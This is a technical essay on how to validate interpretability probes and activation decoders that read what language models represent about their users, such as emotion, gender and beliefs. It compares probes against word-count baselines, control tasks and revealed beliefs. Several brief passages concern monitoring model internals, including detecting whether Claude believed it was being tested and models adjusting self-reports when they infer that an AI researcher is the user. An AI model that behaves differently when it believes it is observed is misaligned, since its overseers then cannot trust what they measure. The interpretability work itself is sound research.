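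A fixed emotion classifier always gives the same output for the same text, so the ceiling is 1. The floor depends on how much the classifier relies on individual words. In *AIPsy-Affect*, Keeman (2026) tested one classifier on 192 short stories that evoke an emotion without naming it. The classifier identified the right emotion in 5.2% of these stories and in 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words. Labels from such a classifier mostly follow the emotion words, so a probe's agreement with them can show little beyond sensitivity to those words.

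When a language model rates the texts, the ceiling depends on how repeatable its ratings are. If it rates the same text differently each time, the text can predict only the average rating, so the ceiling for a single rating is the share of the variance that lies between texts, which the intraclass correlation coefficient estimates. In the call-centre study, that share was close to zero for shifts in arousal, so a probe tested against single ratings of them could hardly succeed, whatever the probed model represented. Averaging several ratings would raise the ceiling, but a high U would still show only that the probe agrees with another model's interpretation of the text.

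With self-reports, the floor is low. For the long pandemic texts it was at most about 0.16, if O is the counts of the 1,000 most frequent words. Nobody knows the ceiling, but it must be well below 1, since people don't put everything they feel into a message. Suppose it is 0.40 for these texts and a probe has an R² of 0.28. Then

U = (0.28 − 0.16) / (0.40 − 0.16) = 0.5.

Setting the ceiling to 1 would have given a U of only 0.14. An R² of 0.28 is much better evidence than the 0.85 that a probe might reach against LIWC, because word counts alone could not have produced the 0.28. One way to estimate the ceiling is to train the strongest available text model on the same reports. If that model misses something, the estimated ceiling will be too low and U too high.

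This suggests using the dictionary score as a baseline for the probe. On the long pandemic texts, for example, a probe would need an R² above about 0.1 to improve on LIWC's anxiety score. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich baselines, which for user states could be message length, LIWC scores, counts of all words, and then short phrases. A probe that beats LIWC but not the full word counts may only be responding to anxious words that LIWC's lists leave out.

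*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) reports a baseline of this kind for emotions. The study trained probes on a small Llama model using 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labeled with one of ten emotions. On new descriptions, the best probe was 63.6% accurate, a TF-IDF word classifier was 54.6% accurate, and guessing would be 10% accurate. The words alone therefore account for 44.6 of the probe's 53.6 points above chance. With the ceiling set to 1, U is 0.20. The real ceiling must be lower, because the labels include both "afraid" and "terrified", and no reader could be sure that "Passing of my mother" belongs under "devastated" rather than "sad". So 0.20 is an underestimate, though a stronger word classifier would lower U.

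### Control tasks, random networks and conditional probing

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a flexible probe could learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

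| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network probe can memorise random labels almost as well as it learns real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised a great deal.

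Like a control task, a dictionary gives each word a fixed label regardless of context, so the test is easy to adapt. A researcher could draw up a random list with as many words as the anxiety list and similar word frequencies, score the messages with it, and train a probe to predict that score. If this probe does about as well as the one trained on anxiety scores, the anxiety probe's success shows little more than that the activations preserve information about which words the messages contain.

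Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that other evidence suggested was highly selective, but the method reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task and scored as the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe, not from the model's representations.

Another safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *No Training Required* (2019) combined ready-made word vectors with randomly initialised sentence encoders and found that classifiers on top performed surprisingly well. Even an untrained network passes on much of the information in its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends measuring how far a trained model improves on random versions of itself. In one experiment, it kept the word vectors of a small language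 model and randomised the rest of the network 100 times. Probes for the locations of places did only slightly better on the trained network than on the random versions, although by the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance. A probe for a LIWC score would probably also do well on the random versions, because they still receive all the words.

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy from a probe's can hide something that the model contributes. Suppose a word classifier is right about 80% of users and a probe about 70%, but the probe is right about many of the users whom the classifier gets wrong. Subtraction gives −10 points, as if the activations were useless. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on the baseline features B together with the activations H, and another on B alone, then compute

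gain = performance(B and H) − performance(B).

If a probe given only the user's words is right about 80% of users, and a probe given both the words and the model's activations is right about 88%, the activations add 8 points. In the language model RoBERTa, this method showed that part-of-speech information absent from the initial word vectors lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested. When the target is a dictionary score and the baseline is word counts, the baseline already predicts the target perfectly, so the gain can never be above zero.

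Garg objects that the gain in conditional probing also shrinks when the text becomes less informative. In a simulation, changing the data reduced the gain from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the model recovered about 95% of the headroom both times. A probe's smaller gain on short messages than on long ones may therefore only mean that the short messages contain less information.

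Other probing work now uses word baselines. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, uses baselines built from character sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the input vectors before the network processes them. It also never splits texts from the same source between the training and test sets, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the source.

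### Changing the wording and keeping the request

Editing a message shows which words a probe responds to. The experiment with 520 pairs of messages, described earlier, started from 48 neutral messages. Adding an emoji moved the gender probe's sum by an average of 0.62, compared with 0.035 for random edits. The emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Moving it from the end of the message to the middle preserved 89% of the effect, so its position next to the last token wasn't the main cause. More complex grammar moved the education probe about as strongly as explicit personal information did. Repeating the edits with probes on three other models produced nearly the same pattern of sensitivities.

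These edits show that wording affects the probes, but a word classifier would also respond to emojis and complex grammar, so the edits can't show whether the model first infers something about the user. Running the same pairs through a word classifier trained on the same labels would help, since only edits that affect the probe and the classifier differently would be evidence of something beyond wording.

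Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared phrasing with a more explicit sign of gender. They had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. In a separate test, they added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name.

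Probes on a small Llama model identified the phrasing with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with only 71.7%. Requests phrased with features associated with women also generally got plainer, less formal replies, while the names had virtually no effect.

The phrasing probe is almost perfectly accurate, but calling it a "user gender" probe would be misleading, because its labels describe hedges and pronouns that GPT-4 inserted. A simple search for those features would probably do nearly as well. The name probe's 71.7% accuracy is also misleading. A lookup table of the names would be right every time, but the probes used activations averaged over the whole prompt, where a single name has little effect. The low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to represent the name.

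Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender, but the results fit at least as well with a model that responds directly to informal style. If the replies depended on a belief about the user's gender, a female name should have had some effect, unless the model didn't take the name to be the user's.

### Removing the telltale words

A stricter test removes the words that a dictionary would count. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, used 96 short stories that convey emotion only through events, such as a table set for two beside an urn, and paired them with neutral stories on the same topics. In six Llama and Gemma models, probes separated emotional from neutral stories almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.999. Without emotion words, AUROC for telling eight emotions apart dropped by 1 to 7%, with the largest drops in the smallest models. Most of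 the stories contained no words from emotion-word lists, so a probe could succeed on them even if its results didn't match a dictionary score at all.

Removing emotion words doesn't remove every clue in the wording. In Keeman's larger collection, the word-based tool VADER still gave the emotional stories different scores from the neutral ones, because of words such as "death" and "wrong". A word classifier trained on the stories could learn these clues, so the baseline a probe must beat is higher than the emotion-word lists suggest. The emotions also belong to characters in a story, so the results are evidence that models represent emotional situations, but not that they attribute emotions to the user.

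*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) tested whether information about a user survives a change of subject. GPT-5-mini played users who thought a claim was true, thought it was false, or were unsure. One of the 121 claims was that the Great Wall is visible from space. The conversation then moved to unrelated topics for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question. Probes on Qwen3-8B predicted the user's view of claims that were not in the training data.

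| Where the probe reads | Probe | Word classifier | U, with the ceiling set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first message | 93.1% | 86.4% | 0.49 |
| End of the last message | 81.7% | 57.9% | 0.57 |

The probe became less accurate over the conversation, but its lead over the word classifier grew from 7 points to 24. The wider lead could still come from wording, because the first message remains part of the conversation, and a word classifier applied to that message had scored 86.4%, more than the probe's 81.7%. The words were still informative, but a simple classifier had more trouble finding them among unrelated ones. The probe shows that the model makes information from the first message available at the end of the conversation, but the model may not have inferred anything beyond the words.

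Another experiment supports this reading. When the researcher blocked attention from the last token to the part of the first message that revealed the user's view, and retrained the probes, accuracy fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The model seems to look up the information when needed. Steering along the probe's direction had no reliable effect on the replies, so the experiment didn't establish that the model uses the information.

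### Keeping the words and changing whom they describe

Viégas and Wattenberg's answer to the "word model" question was to keep the expensive car and change its owner. They compared the socioeconomic probe's predictions for "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", using a range of brands from Kia upwards, and took the result as support for a user model. If z is the probe's sum before the sigmoid, the important quantity is

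D = [z(I, Rolls-Royce) − z(I, Kia)] − [z(George, Rolls-Royce) − z(George, Kia)].

A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word always has D = 0, because replacing "Kia" with "Rolls-Royce" changes its sum by the same amount in either sentence. A probe that responds to the brand only when the user owns the car has a positive D, which no such classifier could produce. The calculation has to use z rather than the probability, because the sigmoid's curvature alone can make D nonzero.

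The test can be stricter for anxiety. "My sister is calm but I am terrified" and "My sister is terrified but I am calm" contain the same eight words, so LIWC gives them the same score and a classifier based on word counts can only guess. A probe that reliably separates such pairs must be using information about who is terrified. The pairs need varied grammar, because a classifier that counts two-word phrases could separate these two sentences by looking for "am terrified". The work that introduced the 520 message pairs reports that the four demographic probes, unlike the mood probe, clearly respond to the user in particular.

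## The user's actual state and the model's belief about it

A probe that correctly identifies which sister is terrified may still give a result that differs from what the user reports. The model may be wrong about the user, and a probe that reads the model correctly will then give the same wrong result.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English messages in another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigates one Russian reply with two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the message. The team later found training data that would explain this, in which prompts had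 been translated into English but their replies had been left in the original language. A probe for the user's native language would probably have output "Russian" here, whether or not the user was a native Russian speaker.

### Accurate labels and faithful probes

A probe is faithful when its output matches the model's belief. If a user is anxious, the model may or may not believe that they are, and a yes/no probe may or may not be faithful to that belief. This gives four possibilities, and the text score can be right or wrong in each.

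| Model's belief | Probe's output | Score is right ("anxious") | Score is wrong ("calm") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: anxious | Faithful: anxious | Agree | Disagree |
| Right: anxious | Unfaithful: calm | Disagree | Agree |
| Wrong: calm | Faithful: calm | Disagree | Agree |
| Wrong: calm | Unfaithful: anxious | Agree | Disagree |

A probe can agree with a correct score of the user's state because the model is right about the user and the probe reads the model's belief accurately. It can also agree because the model is wrong and the probe misreads its belief. More accurate scores don't solve this problem. Even if we checked the probe against the user's own honest and accurate report, an accurate probe would seem wrong whenever the model was wrong about the user.

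Let b be the share of users about whom the model is right, and f the share for whom the probe matches the model's belief. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the earlier formula for wrong labels gives the probe's accuracy about real users as bf + (1 − b)(1 − f), which stays the same if b and f are swapped. An accuracy of 70% could therefore arise because the model is right about only 70% of users and the probe always matches its belief, or because the model is always right and the probe matches its belief for only 70% of users.

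A probe that predicts users' actual states more accurately can be a worse measure of the model's belief about them. A probe trained on users' actual states can learn from clues in the wording that play no part in the model's belief. If such a probe is right about 80% of users and the model is right about 70%, the probe's output must differ from the model's belief for at least 10% of users.

Another disadvantage of text scores is that LIWC gives a message the same score whichever model the researcher is testing, even though two models can form different beliefs about the user from that message.

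### How follow-up requests reveal a belief

At the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, developed a label that comes from the model's own behaviour. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro has treated the user as French. The method turns assumptions like this into labels:

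1. The researcher adds a follow-up request whose answer depends on the attribute. "Where can I renew my driver's license?" can show which country the model takes the user to live in.
2. The model answers, usually several times.
3. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, acts as a judge. It reads each answer and chooses the value of the attribute that the answer assumed, or "none of the above". It chooses again with the options in other orders, since the order can affect the choice.
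4. The researcher averages the judge's probabilities for each value a over all N answers and m orders:

p(a) = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(a).

These averages are the revealed belief, and the value with the highest average is the label. Suppose a user asks what to wear to a wedding. One answer recommends a dress, and the judge gives "female" 0.9 and "none of the above" 0.1. Another recommends smart clothes, and the judge gives "female" 0.1, "male" 0.1 and "none of the above" 0.8. The average for "female" is 0.5, narrowly ahead of 0.45 for "none of the above", so the label is "female".

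A model may also assume something about a user without evidence. Llama tends to assume that users live in the United States, so an answer that treats the user as American shows little about what Llama inferred from the conversation. When building their training data, Choi and colleagues therefore also ran each request without the information about the user, and required that adding it raise the probability of the correct value by more than 0.01.

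The training set, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes. In each example, a system prompt (background instructions that the user normally doesn't see) states a fact about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month. The user then asks a question to which the fact is relevant, such as how many calories to eat. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the fact, which left about 20% of the examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 26% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Because this filter removes every example in which the model's belief is wrong, SynthSys can't distinguish a method that detects the model's beliefs from one that detects facts about the user. Distinguishing them requires conversations in which the belief and the fact differ.

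### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Choi and colleagues trained a decoder instead of relying on a separate linear probe for each attribute. A decoder is a language model that receives another model's activations together with a question in English and answers the question. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this way of training a decoder in *LatentQA*. For example, they might tell a model to act like a pirate and then ask it what colour the sky is. The decoder, a copy of the same model, receives the activations in place of ordinary words, followed by a question such as "What is the model's goal?", and learns to answer "To sail the Seven Seas".

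The decoder could cheat by reading the pirate instruction directly from its activations. Pan and colleagues therefore left those out of some examples and supplied only the activations for the question about the sky. Attention has already carried some information about the instruction forward to those tokens. Choi and colleagues did the same with SynthSys by taking activations from the user's message and never from the system prompt. Training adjusts the decoder to maximise the average of

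log p(answer | question, activations).

A linear probe outputs only the attribute it was trained on, whereas a decoder can accept questions about attributes that weren't in its training data. To test this, Choi and colleagues trained some decoders on 74 of the attributes and held out the other six, which included gender and age group.

### Results on real conversations

PRISM is a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, with a survey of each participant's background. In these conversations, the model's revealed belief about a user's gender often differs from the user's actual gender, because people seldom mention their gender when they ask about topics such as credit card debt. The decoder for the smaller Llama matched the gender users reported in the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's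 revealed belief 73% of the time.

If both figures cover the same conversations, the decoder correctly reported a mistaken belief in at least 12% of them. Scoring it against users' stated gender would count all of these as errors. How good the 73% is depends on how evenly the revealed beliefs divide between men and women. If the model took 70% of the users for men, a decoder that always answered "male" would score 70%. A word classifier trained on the revealed beliefs would give a baseline for how accurately wording alone predicts them.

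The decoder also predicted revealed beliefs better than a linear probe trained on users' stated gender. Choi and colleagues consider this important because researchers commonly train probes on true labels to find out what models believe. But the two methods differ in their input as well as their labels. The decoder reads the activations for the user's whole last message, whereas the linear probe reads only those for five tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Comparing linear probes that differ only in their labels would isolate the effect of the labels.

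The larger Llama's decoder matched users' stated gender in only 47% of PRISM conversations, about as often as a coin toss would. Either the decoder works badly on this model or the model represents these users' gender inaccurately, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Asking the model directly was much less accurate, at 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

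### Testing consistency and control

Choi and colleagues test a decoder for consistency and control. Consistency is how often its answer matches the model's revealed belief, and control is whether the information it reads affects the model's behaviour. To measure control, they adjust the model's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gives a different answer, such as "female" instead of "male". They then put the changed activations back into the model and check whether its revealed belief has changed.

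Some decoders do well on the first test and badly on the second. A version that read only layer 15 of the smaller Llama identified user attributes about as well as one that read every layer. When the researchers adjusted the activations, both decoders' answers changed as intended. The model's behaviour usually changed to match with the all-layer decoder, but changed much less with the layer-15 decoder.

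This could mean that the layer-15 decoder reads information the model doesn't use, but another experiment suggests that the decoder is better at reading the model than at steering it. Choi and colleagues found small groups of neurons that influence whether the model takes the user to be from France, India or South Korea. Changing those neurons directly shifted the model's behaviour, and the layer-15 decoder's answers followed the shift as closely as the all-layer decoder's did. The poor steering may instead come from the 20-step adjustment, which can produce changes that alter the decoder's answer but hardly affect the model.

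Testing how well a decoder reads user attributes cannot replace testing how well it steers the model, or vice versa. On SelfDescribe, a set of short self-descriptions that hint at an attribute, a decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' general data read user attributes almost perfectly but steered poorly. Decoders trained on unfiltered SynthSys data read somewhat worse than those trained on filtered data but steered about as well.

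Tests of control also need a discriminant check, which measures whether an edit meant for one attribute affects others. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compressed what a model represents about its user into 128 numbers that they could edit. In the smaller Llama, their targeted edits changed the model's answer about the intended attribute 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits. The targeted edits also changed its answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a model might infer a person's income partly from education, but they still mean that an edit's label doesn't describe everything it changes.

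### Whose belief does the decoder report?

A decoder is a language model, so it can make its own inferences about the user. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA decoder with access to Llama's activations answered 64% correctly, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. In another experiment, they trained the decoder on facts about invented people, but did not train the model under study on them. The decoder still answered 12% to 45% of questions about these people correctly, depending on the topic. Guessing explains part of this, since each fact had at most ten possible values, but Li and colleagues conclude that a decoder's answers often come from its own knowledge.

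Choi and colleagues' decoder could likewise recover the user's message from the activations and guess the user's gender from it. Its guess could often match the model's belief, because the decoder is a modified copy of that model. The neuron experiment is evidence against this, because the decoder's answer changed although the message didn't. However, the experiment covered only three nationalities and no temporary user states.

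Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the basis of a decoder's answers open to inspection. They reduced each token's activations to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768 and gave the decoder only those. After training on SynthSys, it matched a LatentQA decoder on two held-out attributes, gender and age. For one user whom the model took to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name was in the conversation. A researcher can see that the answer is based on men's names and judge whether that counts as a belief about the user. *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes that researchers had trained and tested earlier decoders of this kind only on narrow tasks, so success with held-out user attributes may not carry over to very different questions.

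### Errors in revealed beliefs

Revealed belief is closer than a text score to what a dashboard should show, but the follow-up request used to reveal it can determine the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. On PRISM, they found only two requests that worked well, a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life and an obituary, and these worked only for gender and only with the smaller Llama. For the larger model and the other attributes, every request they tried was heavily biased. The evidence from real conversations that decoders match beliefs better than facts therefore comes from one lasting trait, gender, in one small model.

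The researchers kept a PRISM conversation only if both requests revealed the same gender. This probably removed many conversations in which the model had no clear belief, so the 73% may not apply to those. The two requests can also agree because they share a default. Most Wikipedia biographies are about men, and obituaries may have a similar bias, so a model with no belief about the user's gender could write about a man both times.

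The judge also makes errors. Stronger models sometimes caught mistakes by GPT-4.1-mini, and Huang and colleagues describe the SynthSys labels as noisy. If the judge and the decoder share a stereotype, such as treating an interest in cooking as female, their agreement will overstate how well the decoder recovers what the model represents.

A model can also have a belief that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model navigate a small maze. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and moved towards it anyway. The LessWrong post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* similarly found that a small Llama model encoded its users' age but was poor at acknowledging it or acting on it.

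The problem also arises with users in distress. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 frontier models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a suitable crisis service. In most of these conversations, the model offered some other route to human help. But a judge who looked only for referrals to a crisis service would too often conclude that the model hadn't noticed the crisis.

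Newer models may show more behaviour that researchers can use to detect what they believe about users. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can report lower confidence about their own behaviour when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. Asking for an obituary is not an obvious way to detect that belief, so researchers may have to find suitable behaviour separately for each attribute and model.

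### Eliciting a belief about stress

Life summaries and obituaries are unsuitable for testing whether a model thinks a user is stressed, because they describe a whole life and stress may last only an afternoon. Holmov and colleagues instead show the model a real conversation and ask a multiple-choice question about whether the user is most likely neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited. They vary the options' wording and order, so "stressed" may appear as "overwhelmed" or "under pressure", and average the model's probabilities over all versions.

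They check these answers in three ways. The models gave no usable answer in fewer than 5% of cases on average across 13 attributes. Individual versions of a question matched the majority answer 72% to 78% of the time. The third check is normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a) / log K,

where K is the number of options. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it spreads it evenly. The averages for the three models ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, so the answers contained some information but were often uncertain. One model, OLMo-3-7B, rated 82% of users as emotionally neutral, so a test on stress needs a measure that gives the rarer states enough weight.

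These labels can reveal problems that role-played labels don't. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages with explicit cues, such as "I don't have much money". The probes for the smaller Llama had a macro-F1 of 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.43 on the beliefs the model formed in natural conversations, where guessing would give about 0.34. Probes trained on those beliefs reached 0.70. The comparison somewhat favours these probes, because their training labels came from the same multiple-choice procedure as the test labels. Holmov and colleagues also acknowledge that the beliefs may depend on how they elicit them. A question about emotional state may prompt the model to infer something it wouldn't otherwise have computed.

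Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, looked for signs of a user's passing state in a model's ordinary replies. They split Reddit posts by people seeking support into short fragments and sent them to a chatbot one at a time. As a probe's estimate of the user's distress rose, the chatbot devoted less of its replies to teaching (giving facts, skills or explanations). This held for both models tested, over more than 6,200 turns.

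Star and colleagues say that the probe should recover the chatbot's own estimate of the user's distress and needn't agree with human ratings. However, they trained it on labels that another language model assigned from the text, so it may have learned that model's estimate instead. The drop in teaching may also be a response to the text itself, since someone describing a painful event gives the chatbot less to explain. Steering the distress direction while keeping the messages fixed would help separate these explanations.

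Measuring a revealed belief about stress would require follow-ups that don't mention the user's mood but leave room for the model to assume one. After the turbulence question, the researcher could ask, "Write the text I might send my sister tonight," or "Plan my evening before the flight." Each request should start from a separate copy of the conversation, because answering one could change what the model represents about the user before the next one. The judge should see only the request and the reply. If it also saw the user's earlier messages, it could infer stress from those, and the label would become another score of the user's text.

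The model's default matters here too, and it may depend on the subject of the conversation. Suppose the text to the sister sounds stressed in 60% of replies after the traveller's question, but also in 45% after a neutral question about meals on the same flight. The traveller's question then raised the rate by only 15 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with several follow-up requests would show whether the increase depends on one particular request.

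The labels would still need testing, since nobody can observe the belief they stand for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same problem in detecting whether Claude believed it was being tested. They created inputs that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether their readings changed accordingly. For stress, a researcher could add to a message that the user has slept only three hours, or that the question is for a friend. A good label should rise in the first case and fall in the second, even if a dictionary score stays the same.

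### When the real user is the right target

A probe that alerts staff when a user is in distress has to be right about the user. If the model represents a suicidal user as calm, a faithful probe will output "calm" and staff won't be alerted. This failure may not be rare in weaker models. On *DistressBench*, Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising a crisis, while the median model met 82.5%. Clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the distress or can show recognition indirectly, so Maverick may have recognised more than its replies showed, but a safety system shouldn't depend on that.

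To estimate a user's actual state, researchers should train and test the probe on users' own reports or clinicians' assessments. The probe can use information in the activations that the model ignores, and it is an advantage if the probe is more accurate than the model's belief. The probe should also beat a classifier that reads only the text, because otherwise the simpler classifier would be enough.

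A developer who wants to know why a chatbot failed a distressed user could run both kinds of probe. If the distress probe detects distress but a faithful belief probe reads "calm", the model's activations contain signs of distress that its belief about the user doesn't reflect. If both probes indicate distress and the reply still leaves out the crisis service, the fault lies in how the model acts on its belief.

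## Studies that compare internal representations with outside measures of people

Checking a probe that detects distress requires people's own reports of how they feel. Researchers have predicted such reports from activations, but in small models that predate today's chatbots. Other studies compare activations with personality questionnaires, the correlations between questionnaires, or emotion labels from another language model, so a good result means something different in each case.

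### Writers who rated their own feelings

The work closest to a user-state probe is *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025). The study used 10,090 essays by 120 workers in the US service industry, who wrote about how they were feeling and rated their valence and arousal up to three times a day, for two weeks at a time. A second collection had 1,837 essays by 180 crowd workers reacting to news articles, with scores for empathy and distress.

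Soni and colleagues ran the essays through four kinds of language model, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, without changing the models. They predicted the ratings from the activations with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. No writer's essays appeared in both the training and the test data. These are the correlations for GPT-2, with activations averaged over all tokens in an essay.

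| Rating | Single essay | Average over two weeks | Person's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Arousal | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Empathy | 0.69 | – | 0.52 |
| Distress | 0.54 | – | 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.60 means that the activations explain 36% of the variance in how negative or positive people said they felt. LIWC's anxiety score explained about 10% of the variance in reported anxiety on the long pandemic texts. The two figures come from different people, texts and ratings, so we can't attribute the difference to the activations. Soni and colleagues compared models with one another but didn't include a classifier that used only words, so we can't tell how much the activations add to what the words alone predict. The words alone may predict a good part of the ratings, because the workers were describing their feelings.

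The result for single essays also mixes two abilities. A probe can notice that someone feels worse than usual today, or that this person is generally unhappy. Suppose half of the variance in valence lies between people, and a probe gives every essay by the same person the same reading. If that reading correlates with people's average valence at 0.75, its correlation on single essays is

0.75 × √0.5 = 0.53,

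although the probe doesn't respond to any change in mood. Correlating each person's readings with their own ratings over time would separate the two abilities, but Soni and colleagues report only correlations that pool everyone's essays.

They interpret the higher correlations for averaged valence as a sign that quick changes of feeling are harder to capture. That may be true, but averaging would raise the correlation even if it weren't, because errors in single ratings and single essays partly cancel out over the 25 or so essays per person in a two-week period.

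For empathy, the figure instead fell from 0.69 on single essays to 0.52 on averages. One possible reason is that a probe could predict empathy by recognising the news article, since a story about a disaster probably makes most readers more sympathetic than a story about a budget. Averaging a person's scores over many articles removes most of that help. Keeping each writer's essays together doesn't prevent this shortcut, because different people can write about the same article.

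User-model probes usually read the last token, but averaging all tokens worked better in the study's tests of GPT-2. The last token predicted single-essay valence at 0.53, compared with 0.60 for the all-token average, and the gap widened to 0.64 against 0.77 for two-week averages. One of the models, HaRT, keeps a separate vector for each author and updates it as it processes more of their writing. In the original version of HaRT, this vector predicted people's average valence at 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the average of ordinary token activations, even though the vector seems the more obvious place to look for a user model.

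### Personality scores on Reddit

Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, compared a language model's vectors directly with psycholinguistic scores. They used 935,102 posts from PANDORA, the collection that also supplied the gender figures in the first section. The posts came from 1,568 Reddit users with scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The task was to predict from one post, averaging about 90 words, whether its author scored above or below the median on a trait.

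Neural networks of the same type used 133 text scores (119 of them from LIWC), an embedding of the post, or both. The embeddings came from a dedicated OpenAI embedding model, so they are not activations of a chatbot.

| Input | AUROC across the five traits |
|---|---|
| 133 text scores | 0.63–0.66 |
| Embedding | 0.82–0.83 |
| Embedding and all text scores | 0.62–0.66 |
| Embedding and selected text scores | 0.80–0.83 |

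The embedding clearly beat the text scores, but part of its lead may come from recognising authors. Each author wrote nearly 600 of the posts on average, and all of an author's posts have the same personality label. Maharjan and colleagues treated every post as an independent sample and don't describe any step to keep an author's posts out of both training and test data. If someone labelled as highly neurotic writes about the same video game every week, a network can learn to associate that game with high neuroticism without learning anything about neuroticism. A network trained on the text scores could do the same, but those 133 numbers identify a person's favourite subjects much less precisely than an embedding does.

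Maharjan and colleagues conclude from the combined results that embeddings already contain the relevant linguistic information. But the third row of the table suggests a training failure. A network given both inputs could reach 0.82 by using only the embedding, yet its performance fell to the level of the text scores alone. The network evidently failed to use the embedding once the text scores were added, so the result can't show that LIWC adds nothing.

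They also correlated LIWC scores with the embedding itself, after reducing it to its main dimensions of variation. For neuroticism, the strongest correlation was 0.63, between one dimension and LIWC's score for political words. They present this as evidence of convergent validity, but it shows only that the embedding encodes whether a post is about politics. It is also the highest of 144 correlations (12 LIWC scores by 12 dimensions), and the highest of so many is more likely to look impressive than one chosen in advance.

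### Correlations between psychological scales

Lonely people tend to be less satisfied with their lives. If a language model represents loneliness and life satisfaction as related in the same way, its directions for the two should point in roughly opposite ways. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this idea using 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires, which cover 16 traits and states, including loneliness, life satisfaction, negative feelings and personal distress.

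The researchers showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire, told it to respond as that person, and asked it the questions from the other six. They repeated this for every student and questionnaire with 14 versions of Llama and Qwen. They then correlated each model's answers on each scale with the students' real scores on the others, and compared these correlations with those among the students' real scores.

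Larger models mostly reproduced the pattern of correlations but exaggerated the differences between them. For the largest, Qwen 14B Instruct, the two sets of correlations agreed at 0.81, with a slope of 1.53. At that slope, if one pair of scales correlates 0.10 more strongly than another among the students, the difference is about 0.15 in the model's answers. The smallest models had slopes near 0.5, so they understated the differences.

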